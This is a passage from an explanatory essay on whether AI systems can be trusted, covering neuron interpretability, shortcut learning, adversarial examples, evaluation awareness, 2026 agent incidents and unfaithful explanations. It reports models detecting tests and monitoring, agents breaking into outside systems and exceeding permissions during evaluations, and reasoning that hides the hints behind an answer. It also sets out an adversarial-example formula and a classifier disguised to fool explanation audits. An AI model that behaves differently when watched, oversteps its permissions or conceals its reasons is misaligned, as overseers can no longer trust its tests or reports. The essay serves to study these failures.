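Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised the most detailed objections reported in the press. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

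His other objection is that even if every label were right, understanding some of what a neuron does wouldn't guarantee a complete picture. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is silly, but the number of possible combinations is a serious concern. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

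Cammarata compares a neural network to a crossword, in which each solved clue narrows the possible answers to others, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding one part. On this view, a researcher looking for deception should map the ordinary neurons first, then see which ones contribute to deceptive behaviour. He describes the hope that this might be most of what interpretability needs as highly speculative.

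### The technical paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups and uses only a few groups for each token (a word or piece of a word).

Tigges and colleagues address the looseness that bothered Nanda by examining what a neuron does in the network, as well as which texts activate it. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then used these connections to sort its firings into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

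They also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons in the chosen groups on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. So someone interpreting the model might be able to ignore most of the weak activity that makes neurons look messy.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested what the descriptions could predict. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched off a neuron and substituted the activity its description predicted, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Using the descriptions, they wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

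This is much better evidence than a plausible label, but the 95 per cent figure can mislead when strong firing is rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of the passages where it doesn't. In a thousand ordinary passages, the judge would flag the right one and about fifty wrong ones. A description can therefore distinguish typical cases from random text and still be too vague to find the neuron's firings in real use. The 73 per cent result covers only strong activity.

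### Tests by others

Two outside checks appeared within three weeks. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, undivided models.

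Although larger models are sparser in one sense, they are in some ways harder to read. Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, no person could read through them to understand how the model processes one token. AI agents might be able to, but people would then have to trust the agents' summary.

The group also found that Goodfire's test had left one set of neurons on throughout, because the model uses it for every token. With that set included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the share needed fell to 12 per cent. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

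The other check was more favourable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap worked in a research programme at Anthropic, a company that had done much to popularise autoencoders. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

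That supports Cammarata's view that many neurons are less muddled than they look, but the difficulty remains for practical uses. An auditor who monitors the John neuron for reasoning about breaking passwords will get false alarms from text about the Bible.

### Whether features could be everything

Autoencoders and single neurons are rival ways of dividing a network into parts, but supporters of either can make the same two assumptions, which *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* sets out. The first is that everything a network represents consists of features with directions, and the second is that each feature has a meaning a person can grasp. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. The essay points out that the first could be true without the second, because many of the features might correspond to no concept that people have.

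The first half may be wrong too. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction carries the information. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says that a rabbit takes up several dimensions in a vision model, with the ears in one place and the face in another. He expects researchers to need several different tools. He thinks the neurons Cammarata studies are already fairly tractable, but the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, needs another method.

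Networks can still be readable despite these findings. A circle of weekdays, for example, is easy to understand once somebody has noticed it. But the findings make it harder to know when a catalogue of features is complete, because a method that looks for directions will split a circle into several odd features or miss it.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America. That estimate and the figure of 90 per cent of neuron poles explained can both be roughly right, just as a person could know what every word in a long contract means without knowing what the contract commits her to. Olah has suggested that a large part of what networks contain may be impossible to observe. The writer Dean Ball quotes that remark in Hyperdimensional's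 *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an otherwise hopeful account of the essay, and warns that Cammarata could be right about neurons but wrong about what follows from that.

### What a reading must achieve

To support trust, a reading must let people predict how a system will behave. It must first be faithful, meaning that it describes the process that actually produced the output. Researchers usually check this by intervening on the network. If a reading attributes a mammogram network's higher score to ragged edges, removing that feature should lower the score. A language model's written reasoning needs the same kind of check.

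A reading must also cover enough of the network. Researchers often measure coverage by the average error after they remove or replace everything they haven't explained, as Tigges and colleagues did. But an average can hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose a model sabotages its work on one request in a million. Removing the neurons responsible would hardly change its average error, so a reading that leaves them out could still appear nearly complete.

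A reading must also predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, because success on familiar text is weak evidence of success in the situations that worry people. The post proposes testing the descriptions on invented patterns, nonsense, and prompts designed to break a model's rules. It also suggests that a reading should help us predict the model's behaviour better than we could from the prompt alone.

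Few readings meet all these demands, but how many of the demands matter depends on the purpose. An auditor needs one faithful reading to show that a mammogram network relies on the hospital's label in the corner of the image, but she needs to have read everything that could affect the score to show that the network relies on nothing improper. Nanda had given up on the second kind of claim before the essay appeared. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to the robust guarantees some people want. He said he had become a convert to probes, simple detectors that researchers train on a network's activity, and wanted a portfolio of such methods, each adding some confidence.

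Work on neurons has begun to contribute to that portfolio. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained for the job. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An evaluator who only asked such a model questions could easily have judged it safe.

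## Whether good test results carry over to use

Trusting a system because of its test results means assuming that it will behave the same way in use. That assumption fails if the network has learned something that predicts the right answer only in the data its developers collected, or if somebody alters its inputs to cause errors. Recent language models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A model that has only learned to hide dangerous knowledge can pass a safety test and still be unsafe.

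### Shortcuts

Developers usually split their data at random, train a network on one part and test it on the rest. Both parts then come from the same sources, such as the same hospitals and machines, so a pattern that holds by accident in one part normally holds in the other too. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on test data of this kind but fails when conditions change.

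Their simplest demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, it did no better than guessing. People would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training data favoured shape over position. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller.

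A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did well at the hospitals that had supplied its training images, but poorly at others. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for example from a metal token that appeared on their scans, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was at each one.

This shortcut can produce a respectable score. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, and pneumonia is present in 40 per cent of the scans from one and 2 per cent from the other. A network that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of about 0.79 on the combined scans. Within either hospital, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

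Collecting more data does not reliably help. Cows stand on grass in most photographs, however many are collected, so a network can still learn to rely on the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one maze found their way by smelling the paint, though they had seemed to be telling colours apart, which was surprising because their colour vision is poor.

### Fifty networks with the same score

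If a shortcut predicts the labels better than anything else in the data, we should expect every network trained on that data to learn it and fail in the same way. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found a separate problem, which is that networks developers would treat as interchangeable can fail in different ways.

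D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data. This is close to Breiman's Rashomon effect, which Rudin welcomes because one of the good models may be simple. D'Amour and colleagues worry about it because training produces one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the test score does not show whether that model will also do well in use.

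In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines chance details of training such as the starting weights. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and on photographs they had degraded in various ways.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
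|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones, so choosing the network with the best test score would not have helped.

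D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model designed for clinics. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random seed, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' AUCs varied more on these images than on the standard test. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras but differed markedly in calibration on the new one, so the same score could mean a different risk depending on which network produced it. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not fully explain these differences.

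An audit of one network is weak evidence about how a retrained copy would handle images from a hospital's new scanner, even if the company trained both on the same data with the same program.

### What wider tests can catch

Someone who would trust a system because it tested as reliable can reply that these were poor tests. D'Amour and colleagues partly agree, and recommend stress tests, which examine a model under conditions chosen to expose a particular weakness. Testers can report results separately for different groups, use data from a new source, or change one thing in an input that shouldn't affect the output and see whether it does.

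These tests can be very effective. In the pneumonia example, the developers could expose the shortcut by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital, using data they already have. Testing at a hospital that supplied no training data would expose it even if nobody had thought of metal tokens. A major advantage of testing is that researchers can discover that a network has failed before they know why.

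But testing a model at a new hospital reveals a flaw only if the conditions that hid it are different there. Trying the pneumonia model from the asthma case at another hospital would not have exposed its flaw if doctors there also gave patients with asthma intensive treatment.

A company can also make a narrower claim, for example that its network is reliable on images from four named types of camera. A hospital can easily check which camera it has, but changes that nobody records, such as technicians positioning patients differently, are harder to notice.

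Monitoring the network in use can reveal some of these changes. If a mammogram network normally flags 500 of a hospital's 5,000 images a year and suddenly flags 900, something has probably changed. But if it misses three more cancers a year, the number of flagged images may fall only from 500 to 497, a change too small to stand out.

I think wider testing is a good answer to shortcuts and underspecification, provided that people test each trained network and repeat the tests when conditions change. Most of the evidence for these faults came from testing. The remaining risk comes from differences between the tests and actual use that testers neither thought of nor happened to include.

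### Small changes that flip an answer

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model give the wrong output. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described a quick way to make one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

```
x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))
```

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, and J is the network's error. The term ∇ₓJ lists how quickly the error rises as each pixel value increases. Back-propagation can calculate this just as it calculates the effect of each weight. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The attacker therefore moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the error. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that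 a larger ε fools the network more often but makes the change easier to see.

One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the inputs that Goodfellow and colleagues altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

They thought the method worked because networks behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a model multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of about 0.01 in size and adds the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.001 in the worst direction, each change shifts the total by only 0.00001, but together they shift it by 10. If the changes went in random directions, most would cancel, and the total would typically shift by only about 0.01. Testing a model with random noise can therefore miss this weakness.

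A weighted sum explains how tiny changes to an input can have a large effect, but it oversimplifies real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond as an input moves towards its adversarial version, and found that they depart more from a weighted sum in that direction than in a random one.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

For several years, many researchers saw adversarial examples as a kind of malfunction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested another explanation on a standard set of small images in ten classes.

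They might take a picture of a dog, for example, choose another class at random, such as "cat", and alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". After they had done this for the whole training set, the labels would have looked meaningless to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones with correct labels.

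The new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original pictures. Since the visible objects no longer had much to do with the labels, the new network must have learned mainly from the alterations. So the patterns that made a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat also occur in real pictures of cats and help to identify them.

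A harder version of the experiment gave every picture in a class the same wrong label. If all the dogs were labelled "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call normal dogs cats and do very badly on the test. The network still labelled 43.7 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. A feature is useful if it tends to go with the correct label, and non-robust if small changes to the input can remove or reverse that connection. Different networks tend to learn the same non-robust features, which explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Keeping a network's weights secret is therefore not enough to protect it.

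Non-robust features explain only some adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network and use no pattern that helps with real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledged that such bugs exist.

A network that uses non-robust features is responding to real regularities, so its high test score isn't luck and gives some reason to trust it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also stresses that these features carry useful information about the world. But people mostly can't see these features, so a radiologist couldn't tell when a new scanner had removed one that her network relied on.

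### How robust the best models are now

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. This has helped a great deal, although it usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs somewhat. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on the same ten-class collection is right 93.6 per cent of the time on normal pictures and 75.3 per cent under a standard set of attacks, which may change each pixel by up to about 3 per cent of its range.

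ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is harder. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four leading robust models. The models correctly classified 71 to 80 per cent of normal photographs, but only 42 to 62 per cent when attackers could change each pixel's value by up to about 1.6 per cent of its range.

Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust models classify pictures as people do. They generated 1,008 pictures to which two of the models gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models matched a participant's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86 per cent of the time.

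The average agreement had to be 50 per cent because the two models gave opposite answers on every picture, so each person's answer matched exactly one of them. The result shows only that none of the four models was clearly closer to people than the others. A better test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. Robust models therefore still give different answers from people on some pictures, but the gap is much smaller than the first result suggests.

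How much this matters depends on whether anyone will attack the system. Few people have both the access and the motive to alter a hospital's mammograms, so a company can reasonably limit its claim of reliability to images nobody has tampered with. The makers of spam filters and public chatbots cannot limit their claims this way, because people will try to defeat those systems. If one input in a billion causes a failure, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who can find that input will cause the failure every time.

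Developers of such systems can hire attackers to test them. OpenAI says that its own staff and outside testers tried to make GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, break its rules, and that Astra was much more resistant than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence, but a failed attack shows only that one attacker failed with one method. A model's accuracy under known attacks is an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst attack, since a better attack could lower it.

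### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also less informative if a model can distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to make this distinction. It separates this capability from a model's tendency to consider whether it is in a test and act on the answer, which is harder to measure.

A model that detects a test might behave better than usual because it predicts that it will be judged. It might also behave worse because it treats nothing in the test as real, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. The results would then make the model look safer, less safe or less capable than it is.

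Li and colleagues collected 746 records of language models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to come from an evaluation. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so the best one rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 89 per cent of the time. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

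These figures probably overstate how often models detect a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The figures also depend on which examples of real use were included. When Li and colleagues compared records of real use from several models, those from Anthropic's Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, whatever the task.

Counting how often a model mentions being in a test can underestimate how often it recognises one, because it may not say so. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that such mentions rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

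In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the internal activity of six open models. In each, they found a direction that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 in the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that the model had noticed a test. The strength of the internal signal also barely predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test. An evaluator who only reads what models write could therefore miss most of their awareness of being tested.

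### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test does no harm unless the model then acts differently. The best way to find out is to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened this signal, models mentioned tests more often, but the experiment did not show whether they behaved more or less safely.

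Anthropic, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing that model's internal signs of being in a test modestly increased some bad behaviour, in particular cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. It had little effect on other tests. The model may therefore be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in the real world than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real request. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

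Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, report a larger effect in smaller models. They chose 200 prompts on which the models were highly aware of being tested. When they removed clues from the prompts and suppressed the internal signal of that awareness, behaviour changed on about 71 per cent of the prompts. Because the prompts were selected this way, the figure is weak evidence about tests in general.

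Anthropic reported that its later Sonnet 5 model mentioned tests significantly more often, and that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The company said the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

Evaluators may be unable to draw conclusions from test results when a model appears to detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an independent organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found signs of this evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples when the model was reasoning at length. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either that the model was well behaved or that it was not.

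A model's ability to recognise tests is a more serious problem for tested reliability than a shortcut is. The 3/n bound assumes that trials resemble use. If a model recognises every trial as a test, a million trials without a failure limit only how often it misbehaves in situations it classifies as tests.

One answer is to make tests more realistic. Li and colleagues describe a method in which researchers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. This works for short conversations, but replaying a job is much harder when an agent, a model that can take actions by itself, spends hours changing files and reacting to the results. Li and colleagues also found that after replies were replaced, the rest of the conversation still contained recognisable traces of the model that had written it.

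Evaluators can also suppress the internal signal during a test, as Anthropic did. This may be the most promising approach, but evaluators must look inside the network and correctly identify the signal to suppress. Defenders of tested reliability would then depend on interpretability research, which they had hoped to do without.

Monitoring a model in real use removes the need to simulate that use in a test. OpenAI says it monitors everything that Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their written reasoning. But this evidence comes only after people have begun to rely on the system, and Transformer reports that Astra can also detect when somebody is monitoring it.

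### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security evaluation went beyond it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These tests were themselves dangerous because the barrier between them and the outside world failed.

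OpenAI responded with a new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task that may lead it to exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that customers get, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A defender of testing would recommend learning from a failure in this way.

The two models ranked in the opposite order in a different test. The Next Web reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyber-security requests switched off. In simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its task unprompted in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

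The tasks and conditions were different, so both results may be right. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its task. A company can honestly report that a model passed a particular test, but the claim that the model stays within its task is broader and needs many different tests. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

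### Whether explicit rules escape these failures

Unlike hand-written rules, rules that a program learns from data can pick up shortcuts from that data. FOIL's definition of an arch fitted all its examples but left out a condition, and the asthma rule reflected how hospitals treated patients. But a person could read either rule and object to it before anyone used it.

Readable models can also be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found the problem in simple models as well as large networks, and a textbook model of an epidemic shows how it arises. Suppose each infected person infects b others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of b − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 if b is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if b is 0.4 and D is 5, so the early figures fit both versions equally well. But in the first version, each person infects three others at the start,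 and about 94 per cent of the population eventually catches the disease. In the second, each infects two others, and about 80 per cent catch it.

We can see from the equation that the next thing to measure is how long people stay infectious, although we can't see which version is right. Nobody could work out what to measure next by inspecting the 50 image networks.

Simple models can also be attacked. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even a plain weighted sum can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. The three rules for predicting rearrest use only age, sex and earlier offences, so an attacker can't combine a large number of tiny changes. But people can still exploit a published rule. If a lender's formula counts the share of available credit an applicant is using, she can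 borrow from a friend to pay off her card the day before she applies.

A rule system can also detect a test if somebody writes a rule for it. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. The cars had passed their official tests, but researchers became suspicious after measuring much higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. Anyone who could read the software and knew what to look for could have found the rule, and people at the company were held responsible for writing it. Nobody wrote such a rule for the language models that Heidari and colleagues studied. In the two models whose earlier versions they could examine, the distinction between tests and ordinary use was already present before developers began training them to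 answer questions.

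## Whether explanations are accurate and help people judge AI

If a network might be using a shortcut, a hospital could ask for an explanation of each score. A radiologist who learned that a metal token in the corner of an X-ray had raised the score would know to disregard that score. But an explanation helps only if it accurately describes how the network reached the score and makes her better at telling the network's good answers from its bad ones. She may be no better at spotting mistakes even with an accurate explanation, and she may stop looking for them if an invented one sounds sensible enough.

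### How LIME explains a single answer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, one of the best-known methods for explaining a single output. It needs no access to the inside of the model. To explain the score of a mammogram, LIME would do the following:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
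3. Get the network's score for every copy.
4. Find the weighted sum of visible patches that best matches those scores, counting copies close to the original more heavily.
5. Show the radiologist the few patches with the largest weights.

The fourth step chooses a weighted sum g that makes this total as small as possible:

```
Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²
```

Here f(z) is the network's score for a copy z, and z′ records which patches are visible in it. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. A simple formula can match a complicated model near one image, even if no simple formula matches it everywhere, and the method relies on this.

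The result depends on which copies count as near. Suppose an image has two suspicious patches, a ragged edge and a cluster of specks. One network gives a score of 1 only if both are visible, and another does so if either is visible. Otherwise both networks give 0. There are four possible copies, and the best-fitting weights for the two patches are these:

| Copies that LIME counts | Network that needs both patches | Network that needs either patch |
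|---|---|---|
| All four, equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| All except the copy with neither patch | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

If LIME counts all four copies equally, the radiologist can't use the weights to tell the two networks apart. If it leaves out the copy with both patches hidden, the second network's weights make both patches look irrelevant, because hiding just one changes nothing. Whoever runs LIME chooses how quickly π falls with distance, and can therefore change the explanation without changing the network.

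Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model behaves in a complicated way even on images close to the one being explained. Patches also can't express some reasons, such as a sepia tone making a photograph look old. They propose measuring how well the weighted sum fits the model and telling the user. When they tried LIME on simple models that used at most ten words to classify a review, it recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that mattered. That is good evidence for models of this kind, but nobody has a list of correct answers to check LIME against for a large network.

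### Saliency maps that ignore the network

Saliency maps, another common kind of explanation, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest map shows how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods alter this calculation to get cleaner pictures, and people often judge these methods by whether the highlighted areas look sensible.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that how sensible a saliency map looks is a poor guide to whether it explains the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that explained the network should have changed completely. The plain map and the GradCAM map did change, but the maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation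 and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the network. Since the object in a photograph usually has clear outlines, a map of its edges looks like a map of the parts of the picture the network used.

Some other methods multiply each pixel's effect by its brightness. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit always shows up. The sign of each value in the map shows whether the pixel counted for or against the answer. Randomising just the top layers was enough to make the signs unrelated to the original ones, but a person looking at the map of a bird could still make out the bird.

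In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training pictures but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. If a hospital trained a network on scans with shuffled diagnoses and got the same maps as with the correct diagnoses, the maps could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

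Researchers still use these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its image classifier changed greatly when the classifier's weights were randomised. A map that passes this test depends on the network's weights, so it is not just detecting edges in the image, but it may still credit the wrong pixels.

### Explanations that hide bias

A company might also want its explanations to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated how it could do this with LIME and with SHAP, a related method that uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for an output among the inputs. They took the records of 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data and made a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone. They then disguised it:

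```
e(x) = f(x)   if x looks like a real defendant's record
       ψ(x)   otherwise
```

The classifier f uses only race, and ψ uses only a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME alters records at random, which produces combinations of features that real defendants rarely have. Slack and colleagues trained another program to recognise these altered records and send them to ψ. The disguised system therefore discriminated against real people but produced harmless results when LIME tested it, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during official tests.

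For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the disguise and 0 afterwards, while the weight of the made-up feature went from 0 to 0.42. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84 per cent of them. The disguised system used against SHAP also agreed with the original classifier on only 91 per cent of real defendants, compared with 100 per cent for the version used against LIME.

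An auditor with records of race could have found the bias by comparing the predictions for Black and white defendants, and this simple test would have been better evidence than a popular explanation method. LIME can also mislead, though less severely, when a company is honest, because it tests the model on unrealistic records, and the model's predictions for those may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

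*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. Using several methods also helps, since Slack and colleagues found that systems built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) points out that every method may give the same wrong explanation, so it also requires each method to give consistent results on relevantly similar cases. Even then, researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare the results with, though Slack and colleagues could tell that LIME was wrong because they had built the classifier themselves.

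Rudin uses failures like these to argue for models that need no separate explanation. Other researchers try to avoid the problem by decoding a network's internal features. Language models seem to offer an easier option, since they can write out their reasoning in plain English.

### Whether language models mention what influenced them

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and a note presenting the answer as obtained through unauthorised access. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning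 should have mentioned the hint.

When a planted hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that included it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief. The figures cover only these cases, so they do not mean that 75 per cent of Claude's reasoning was false.

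The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint nearly every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases. This is more worrying than the first result, because a developer reading the reasoning would probably not have discovered what the models had learned.

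In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public. They acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, and larger models did not do consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests the score was higher because his hints were more explicit and his standard for acknowledging a hint was looser, and says the model may also have changed.

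The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on the standard used. A judge model that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion classed 53.9 per cent of cases as faithful. A method that first searched for phrases like "the professor said" classed 97.3 per cent of the same cases as faithful. The two methods measure different things, because a model can mention a professor in passing and then give an unrelated reason for agreeing with him.

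Users often see only the final answer, which is even less likely than the reasoning to reveal that it came from a hint. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their private reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. For one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suspects that models systematically suppress this information, but a short final answer would leave out many things anyway.

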